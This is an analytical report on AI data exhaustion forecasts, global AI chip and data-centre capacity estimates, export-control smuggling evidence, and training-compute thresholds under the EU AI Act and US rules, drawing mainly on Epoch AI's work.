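| 1.7x | 2022 version | 5.6 | Late 2029 |
| 1.9x | Low end of the 2024 range | 4.7 | Late 2028 |
| 2.5x | Round number close to the 2024 estimate | 3.3 | Mid-2027 |
| 2.8x | AI Index 2025 | 2.9 | Early 2027 |
| 3.0x | High end of the 2024 range | 2.7 | Early 2027 |
| 3.7x | Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes | 2.3 | August 2026 |

The forecast date depends only weakly on the size of the stock. If training datasets grow 2.5x a year, a stock of 100 trillion tokens runs out in the spring of 2026 and a stock of 1,000 trillion in late 2028, so a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by two and a half years.

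Developers can also choose how much text to use for a given amount of compute. Training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B used more than 200, so Epoch AI describes it as overtrained by a factor of ten. Developers overtrain because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. With compute held fixed, overtraining by a factor of *k* takes √*k* times as much text. Overtraining by 5x therefore takes 2.2 times the text and brings the median date forward to 2027, while 100x takes ten times the text and brings it forward to 2025. Under Epoch AI's simple model of developers' profits, even 100x could make commercial sense.

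A developer that is short of text can train a larger model on the same data. Epoch AI estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off, though the larger models would be expensive to run.

### What developers have done since

Taken literally, the 2022 forecast did well. In April 2024, Llama 3's training set of 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, exceeded the estimated high-quality stock of 9 trillion words, within months of the projected date. A year later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, well above the top of the 2022 interval. But these developers reached their totals by using other kinds of text, not by collecting every good book and paper, and their models were better than the earlier ones.

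The growth rate in the 2024 version also looks right so far. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Qwen3, a year later, on 36 trillion. That is 2.4x growth, although two models are too few to establish a trend. At that pace, the largest training set would have about 150 trillion tokens by December 2026, half the estimated stock.

The forecast window has now opened, but it is hard for outsiders to know whether any lab has used up the public stock of text. Stanford HAI describes leading models as training on tens of trillions of tokens, and notes that the recent data are incomplete because the major labs disclose so little.

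Epoch AI's table has one entry of the right size, 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. That is four times the figure for Qwen3. Epoch AI probably calculated this number from an estimate of the model's training compute, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had that much text.

The largest training set with a reliable figure, Qwen3's, is about an eighth of the stock of text that Epoch AI estimates. But OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that all human data for AI training "has been exhausted" and a similar remark about "peak data" by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Musk and Sutskever may know about larger training sets, or they may mean only the best text, which would run out sooner.

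Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write, could in principle make the stock unlimited. In early experiments, models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output got worse. Later work found that developers can avoid this by adding synthetic text to human text instead of replacing the human text. But Stanford HAI's 2026 review found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training. Mixing the two sometimes made training five to ten times faster, but the finished models were no better than those trained on real data.

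Synthetic data has been much more useful in post-training, especially for problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers or runs the code, and training reinforces the attempts that pass, so nobody has to write the solutions. In 2024, Epoch AI already considered maths and coding the fields where synthetic data reliably helped. It also credits newer post-training methods with a tenfold reduction in pre-training compute. By the square-root rule, that would cut the text needed to about a third and delay the exhaustion date by a little over a year. The 2024 forecast includes neither this reduction nor any gain from choosing text better, which Stanford HAI considers an increasingly important source of progress. Stanford HAI's main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model trained on carefully selected data, which it calls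 comparable to the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks. But on the maths test it charts, Olmo 3 scored 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%.

Private text is plentiful but hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens. Using all of it would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. They doubted that anyone would, because doing so would gravely violate users' privacy, the text is probably of lower quality, and it is split among rival companies. Developers have instead bought access to smaller collections. In May 2025, for instance, The New York Times agreed to license its articles to Amazon. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing*, an expert report that does not necessarily reflect the organisation's official views, considers licensing only a partial remedy because it is hard to scale.

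Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has produced just over half of the online content published since January 2025. Forecasting how much human-written text the web will hold in 2030 now requires distinguishing it from machine-written text.

### How the AI Index and others report the forecast

Stanford's AI Index, which also has a policy edition, has covered the forecast in three consecutive years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) printed the 2022 table with its 90% intervals and said that high-quality language data could run out "by 2024". It left out the 20% estimate. Epoch AI had already changed its view by then. Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that Sevilla expected there to be enough public data for another five or six years and was preparing a new paper. News outlets had picked up the older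 date that same week.

The 2025 edition is the most careful of the three. It gives the range from 2026 to 2032 as an 80% interval, explains overtraining, and describes both findings behind the revision. However, it says the new projections differ only "slightly" from the old ones, even though the estimated stock changed thirtyfold. A Stanford HAI (2025) summary for policymakers repeats the eight-month doubling of training sets without a range.

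In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI cuts the forecast to one sentence, writing that "under certain assumptions" the depletion date could fall between 2026 and 2032. It doesn't give the 80% probability or the median, name the assumptions, or mention that Epoch AI had revised an earlier forecast. A government adviser who reads only this edition would not learn that the date in the earlier forecast had already passed, or that the current forecast was two years old.

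The claim became more alarming as others repeated it. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (June 2024) gave the full range in the text but only "as early as 2026" in the headline. Fortune (2024) carried the same Associated Press story, which explained that the researchers had once expected a 2026 cutoff and why they had moved it. The Living Library, a site run by the governance research centre GovLab, took the sentence from the 2026 AI Index and wrote that depletion could come "as early as sometime between 2026 and 2032", which implies that the whole range is only the early end of a longer one.

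In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions data bottlenecks only as one possible reason for progress to slow by 2030.

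## Counting the world's AI chips and data centres

AI hardware is harder to keep secret than training methods, because most chip designers report their revenue to investors and large data centres are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI uses both facts to estimate the world's AI compute, here meaning hardware capacity. It adds up chip sales, which covers nearly every AI chip but doesn't show where the chips went. To see where they probably are, it also tracks individual data centres, though these account for less than half of the world's capacity. The two estimates roughly agree where Epoch AI has compared them for American companies. Both are much weaker for China, whose progress American export controls aim to slow.

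### From revenue to chips

Since chip designers seldom publish unit sales, Epoch AI mostly works backwards from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which covered the launch of the sales dataset in January 2026. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

chips sold ≈ revenue from a type of chip ÷ average price

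Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 422,000 H100-type chips (including the H200) in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90% interval of 356,000 to 501,000. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would have brought in about $10.6 billion.

Adding up chips of different speeds would be misleading, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

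Both speeds are for arithmetic on short, 8-bit numbers, which AI models can often use without losing much accuracy. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion such operations a second, about twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. The published figures imply these conversion rates:

| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia, for the Chinese market | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
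| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.76 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| B200 and B300 | Nvidia | About 2.5 |

Total compute depends on which chips are sold as well as how many. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose 65% from the previous quarter, but their combined compute doubled because a larger share of them were powerful models.

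Peak speed doesn't reliably show how well a chip will do some kinds of work. When a chip runs a finished model, it often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so a chip with faster memory can serve more users than another with the same peak speed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the sales data with an index of how well each chip runs AI agents, and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year while its compute grew only 2.6x. H100-equivalents alone would badly mislead a government that wants to know how many AI agents the existing chips could run.

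The estimates for Huawei and Amazon are rougher than those for Nvidia. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, and it warns readers in its notes not to take the Huawei intervals "too literally". The dataset lists sales of exactly 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024, so Epoch AI probably divided a total for a longer period into equal parts.

In its notes from January 2026, Epoch AI was relatively confident that Amazon had shipped more than two million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. But Amazon disclosed that it had deployed only 1.4 million by early 2026, a figure that Epoch AI cites in the documentation for a later dataset. Chips that Amazon had received but not yet installed could explain some of the difference. If the whole difference comes from an overestimate of sales, the world total was too high by around 400,000 H100-equivalents.

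### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI divides the world's AI compute among its owners and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners, so two of the most important developers would barely appear in a list of owners.

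Epoch AI separately estimates how much compute each of five developers uses. OpenAI's use is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed its capacity in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to H100-equivalents in several steps.

Epoch AI has to decide whether OpenAI meant IT power, which is the most that the computing equipment can draw, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. It gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because facility power would imply that the company had surprisingly few chips.

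Epoch AI also has to guess which chips OpenAI uses. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s.

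Using the power method, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI checked this against OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, which implies 1.64 million at market rental prices. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, with the spending method giving 506,000 and the power method 384,000. Their intervals overlap, and Epoch AI prefers the power method because it starts from a direct disclosure and needs fewer assumptions.

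The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. A rival's claim is not an ideal basis for an estimate, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Spending could be lower relative to capacity because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had a little over a million H100-equivalents.

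Epoch AI's data on individual sites help to check estimates of a company's total computing power. Two Amazon campuses, one almost certainly for Anthropic and the other probably, held Trainium chips equivalent to between 500,000 and 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total of over a million H100-equivalents for the company is believable.

These figures also depend on whether a developer's total includes the hardware that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models this way, and Amazon and Google run Anthropic's. Including this hardware or not changes the estimates by around 10–25%. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it counts the hardware for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. An official who compares the two companies is therefore comparing totals with slightly different definitions.

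### Two growth rates for one industry

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x), doubling every seven months. In Epoch's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024.

The total is a stock and the quarterly sales are a flow, and a stock can grow faster than the flow into it for a while. Suppose that companies bought one unit of compute in 2022 and had two units by the end of that year. Sales then grow 6x in 2023 and 2.5x in each of the next two years, which are roughly the rates Epoch AI found:

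| Year | Units sold | Total at year end | Growth in sales | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 2 | | |
| 2023 | 6 | 8 | 6x | 4x |
| 2024 | 15 | 23 | 2.5x | 2.9x |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 60.5 | 2.5x | 2.6x |

The total grows by an average of 3.1x a year over the three years. By the end, it is still growing slightly faster than sales, but the gap is closing. If sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, the total's growth will settle at that rate.

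In Epoch AI's case, however, the different periods explain more than the difference between stock and flow. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, states that the 3.3x trend also comes from quarterly sales. Epoch AI describes it as growth in total capacity, but it is really a second growth rate for sales, over a longer period that includes the boom after ChatGPT's release. Adding up Epoch AI's entries gives about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, an increase of 5.9x. One year at 6x and two at 2.5x average out at almost exactly the published rate:

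(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

Gaps in the early data may also push the longer trend up a little. The dataset behind the 3.3x figure has no entries for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024. In the first quarter of that year, they account for 232,000 of about 925,000 H100-equivalents. AMD had only just launched its main AI chip, but Amazon and Huawei had been making theirs for longer, so some of the apparent growth comes from Epoch AI starting to count their existing production. The 2.5x rate avoids this problem because it starts in 2024.

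Over three years, capacity grows 36-fold at 3.3x a year and 16-fold at 2.5x a year. The lower rate is the better starting point for planning power stations or estimating future demand for chips, because it describes the market since the boom. Even that rate may be too high, since Bogaart and colleagues report some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that the company had not booked any sales of it by the end of its July quarter.

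### Reading a data centre from orbit

The other way to measure capacity is to estimate it site by site. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, satellite images and its earlier research. It then studies the images and any permits and company statements, and uses models to estimate each site's power, compute and cost, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. Several buildings count as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart.

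Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and AI chips produce a lot of it in a small space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, while an ordinary data centre rack uses 10. Operators put the cooling units on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. TechSpot reports that analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and sometimes count the fans on each one.

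Epoch AI sometimes uses other evidence alongside satellite images. For one site, it also cited Elon Musk's statement that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running there. Estimates for such sites are less independent of the companies than estimates based on images alone.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a difficult case for the method. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. The three-storey buildings look nearly identical, but those in the North zone have very few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't house powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling. Cottier and Bye estimated from the size and number of the cooling units that these four buildings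 could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured ghost images around them. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan appears in a different position in each colour. Cars parked outside one building were another clue.

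A building with enough cooling for a full load may still have empty racks. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area. That reduces 286 megawatts to about 217. Subtracting the building that has not yet opened leaves 170 megawatts in operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a timeline from which the contribution of each building follows:

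| Building | IT power | H100-equivalents | Running by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 | June 2025 |
| 4 | 45 MW | 22,000 | May 2026 |
| 5 | 83 MW | 40,000 | August 2026 |
| 2 | 46 MW | 23,000 | Late December 2026 (forecast) |
| 6 | 135 MW | 37,000 | February 2028 (forecast) |

The gaps between images limit how precise the dates can be. Building 4 still had a crane over it on 5 March 2026 and was running on 12 May, so it could have opened at any time in between.

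No image shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds whatever Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. By their estimate, the three running buildings have about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Using the conversion rates above:

105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.35 ≈ 83,000 H100-equivalents

Their published estimate, which uses unrounded inputs, is 81,000, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

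Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales both to choose the chips for this estimate and to check the result. Horinger would have taken about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, which is plausible for one of its main sites. But the Huawei figures are among the least certain in Epoch AI's sales data, and an error in them would affect both the estimate and the check.

### Seven per cent of Colossus 2

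The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by Musk's SpaceX. Cottier and Bye estimate its capacity at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times Horinger's. If the Colossus 2 estimate is exactly right, the interval for Horinger puts it at 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Their statement that Horinger has less than a tenth is therefore likely to be true, but not certain.

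The occupancy figure alone noticeably affects the estimate, because it describes the whole area rather than Huawei's buildings. If Huawei has filled every rack, Horinger has about 107,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of Colossus 2's capacity. But no plausible correction would bring the two sites close in capacity.

Horinger also gets less compute from each unit of electricity. It needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, needs about 1.2, based on the 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei can partly make up for less efficient chips by building more power capacity, but it cannot so easily make up for having few chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of compute is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

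Another weakness of H100-equivalents is that they don't measure features such as memory. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to hold about 76,000 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips, which would add 37,000 H100-equivalents. Each chip would therefore count as only about half an H100, less than the 910C it will replace. Huawei presumably has other reasons to prefer the new chip, such as better memory.

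Comparing one site in each country also doesn't show how the countries compare overall. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found two other sites, VNET's at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. They may have missed others. China could also spread its chips across many medium-sized sites, which would be harder to find by satellite.

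Outsiders can check some of this work. Epoch AI publishes its spreadsheet for Horinger and outlines the cooling units on its images. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public methodology does not explain in detail how to analyse an image. A government analyst could repeat the arithmetic but might count the cooling units differently. The main alternative the federation mentions, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is available only to paying customers.

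A moving fan in the images shows that a building is running but not how hard its chips are working. Epoch AI puts average power consumption of AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity. Images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, or who is renting them. For the Omaha site, Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user but marks the entry "speculative".

### How much of the world the tracker covers

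The tracker has grown so quickly that any statement about its coverage needs a date. In July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites, with about 12 million H100-equivalents and some 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). By 16 September, Epoch AI reported 86 sites and 44% of deployed compute. In November the tracker had 96 sites with a total facility power of 19.6 gigawatts, and another version of the page lists 99 sites with 20.4 gigawatts.

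The July figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, and the sales data provide a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million by the end of 2025 and supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, which would put the world total at that point at around 20 million. To reach 44 million by July, the total would have had to double in about seven months, which matches the 3.3x trend. This match is reassuring but not conclusive, because Liang's count of sites includes some still under construction, and it isn't clear whether the 12 million does too.

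The share rose from 27% to 44% in about two months mostly because Epoch AI expanded the project and added sites that already existed. For the share to rise that much while the world total was also growing, the tracked capacity must have roughly doubled, and companies could not have built that much in so short a time. An official who plotted the tracker's total over time would greatly overestimate how fast the industry was building.

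The retired list of GPU clusters came from a paper by Pilz and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and captured only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China 15%, while Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, had very little. The Federal Reserve used the cluster data in its note on AI competition. Epoch AI last updated the list in March 2026.

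With a sample that small, the country shares depend on whose clusters are easiest to find. American companies like to announce theirs, while Chinese owners have had reason to keep quiet since the export controls began. Pilz and colleagues also warn that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because people can rent many of them remotely. For example, computing power that a British company rents in Texas counts towards America's share.

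Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a newer dataset based on customs records, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 landed in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is close to the earlier estimate despite the different method, which makes it more credible. The Chinese share is a third lower than the earlier estimate. It is hard to know which is more accurate, because the cluster list is a small sample and customs records miss chips that are illegally re-exported after they arrive.

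Epoch AI has also measured growth at the largest sites, and the results are easy to confuse with those for the whole industry:

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3x | 7 months |
| Capacity sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Capacity from Nvidia's chips alone | Since 2019 | 2.3x | 10 months |
| Compute at the largest data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x | 7 months |
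| IT power at the largest data centre | Since mid-2024 | 2.3x | 10 months |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5x | 9 months |

"AI compute doubles every seven months" could refer to the combined computing power of all the world's AI chips or to that of a single data centre. The largest site has changed several times since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, and Epoch AI's pages are not always up to date. A summary on its website still lists an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known data centre, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, but Colossus 2 now has over a million.

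### Chips that disappear in Malaysia

American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but it could sell the weaker H20 there without a licence until April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 963,000 H20s to China in 2024. These amount to 144,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice Horinger's capacity. Any smuggled chips would add to that total, and neither Nvidia's accounts nor official export records list them as sales to China.

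Epoch AI tried to estimate part of this trade by comparing two countries' records of the same goods. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Most of the remaining $3.2 billion could be smuggled AI hardware, since the average declared price was $80,000 to $150,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs. The October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* says the pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but does not prove diversion. The bullet point at the top of the newsletter is worded less cautiously, describing the data as "suggesting" that the smuggling took place.

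Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. China might record a server as Malaysian because it was made there, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore or Hong Kong, where it stopped on the way. But a $3.2 billion difference is a lot to explain this way.

The prices don't show whether the servers held export-controlled chips either. A typical AI server holds eight chips. In its sales data, Epoch AI assumes a price of $12,000 per chip for both the A100 and the H20. The export controls cover the A100, but Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence for most of the period. Eight of either would cost $96,000, well within the range. Eight H100s would cost $200,000, which is well above the range, so they would fit only if the importers had declared a false value.

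The type of chip also determines how much the smuggling would matter. If all $3.2 billion had been spent on chips at $12,000 each, it would have bought about 267,000. That many A100s would provide 84,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Horinger, while that many H20s would provide only 40,000. Both figures are upper limits, because part of the price pays for the rest of the server.

Other evidence shows smuggling through the region. Prosecutors told an American court that one scheme sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Some of those servers may also be in the Malaysian trade gap, so adding the two figures could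 count them twice.

Investigators who trace individual shipments find far smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a per cent of Epoch AI's estimate. The gap is unsurprising, because C4ADS counts only shipments it can document and smugglers try to avoid leaving records. The true amount probably lies between the two figures, but that range is very wide for anyone deciding how strictly to enforce the controls.

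Malaysia received enough hardware to make the larger figure possible. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan, where manufacturers assemble many AI servers, exported $1.9 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million two years earlier. Malaysia was also building large data centres at the time. Trade records can show that the servers arrived but not whether they stayed, and satellite images of Malaysian data centres can't show whether the racks are full.

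## Compute thresholds in law and the count of models above them

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models they cover. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while American rules have mostly used 10²⁶. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the European threshold. Its estimates help regulators plan and look for undeclared models, but many are too rough to establish whether a particular model exceeds a threshold. Official documents do not support the occasional claim that Epoch AI's data was used to set the thresholds.

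### What the laws require

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | Basic duties for general-purpose models | Published July 2025, not binding |
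| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ FLOP | Export controls on models | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety disclosures and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |

In the AI Act, systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate this compute before the main training run starts, so they may notify the Commission before the model exists. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its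 risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A developer can contest this, although the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is simpler than amending the law.

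EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

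### Why a regulator needs outside estimates

Developers know their own training compute and can notify the Commission, but only those who comply will do so, and their notifications won't show how many models to expect in two years' time. The Commission has few staff to spare if there are more models than it expects. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

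*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, considers how the EU could find undeclared training runs. Two of its four authors, Sevilla and Heim, are founders of Epoch AI. The study suggests estimating training compute from benchmark scores and keeping a map of large computing clusters. Epoch AI already does both and publishes the results. The study also suggests protecting whistleblowers and requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers. The EU would need other governments' help with the cloud companies, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

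### Thirty-three models, and 22 more in doubt

To build its list, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven companies that it knew had enough chips for a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. It then searched benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Any model that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above the threshold became a candidate.

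Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Movie Gen, which Meta trained with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP. It classified OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo models as above 10²⁵ FLOP because their videos were better than Movie Gen's and both companies had plenty of chips.

The 33 models came from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI graded nine entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. If all 22 were above it, the total would be 55.

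This list differs from the set of models that the Commission has to supervise. It ends in mid-2025, so it omits GPT-5 and all models from 2026. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, and this deadline probably applies to nearly every model on the list.

Epoch AI also counts only models that developers have made public. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Commission's guidelines support this for some internal uses, such as running a model that is essential to a service for customers.

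Epoch AI also does not separately count later versions built on the same base model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP.

Lawyers use the list despite these gaps. Lexis+, a legal information service, cited Epoch AI as its source for saying that o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 had already crossed the threshold. It made no distinction between the three models, although Epoch AI has no figure for o1 and rates its estimates for the other two as low-precision.

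### When a factor of two decides the matter

Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, which the French developer Mistral released in February 2024, was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a small error could change whether it counts as above the 10²⁵ threshold. The estimate is based on the cost of training and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud company. If Mistral paid half the assumed price, the same money would have bought 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If only half the money went on the training run, the total would be 5.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

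If Mistral Large's training compute was 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be an ordinary general-purpose model, and Mistral would have to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. At 1.1 × 10²⁵, Mistral would also have to notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic risk. The same duties would apply at 2.2 × 10²⁵, but Mistral would find it harder to argue for an exception, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

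Epoch AI's list gives compute figures for 25 models, and nine of those figures are no more than twice the threshold. Errors of that size are common in estimates from benchmark scores, and Erben and colleagues note that even the two direct methods can disagree by a factor of two.

A developer's own figure should be much more accurate, but it doesn't have to be exact. The European Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly calculates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

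The Commission and Epoch AI may also be measuring different quantities. The legal total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discarded. It excludes failed experiments and the training of any larger model that the new one learns to imitate. Outsiders rarely know these details, so Epoch AI could estimate the compute of the main training run perfectly and still put a model on the wrong side of the legal threshold.

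The legal process starts with the developer's own compute figure. The developer must report it to two significant figures and explain how it got the number. An outside estimate has no comparable role, but it can give the Commission a reason to demand the underlying information. If the developer should have notified the Commission about the model but didn't, the Commission can designate the model and impose a fine.

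An estimate like the one for Mistral Large could justify a request for information but not much more. Erben and colleagues would treat an implausibly large mismatch between a developer's own two calculations, such as a more than tenfold difference, as evidence of non-compliance. A twofold gap between a developer's figure and Epoch AI's is much smaller than that.

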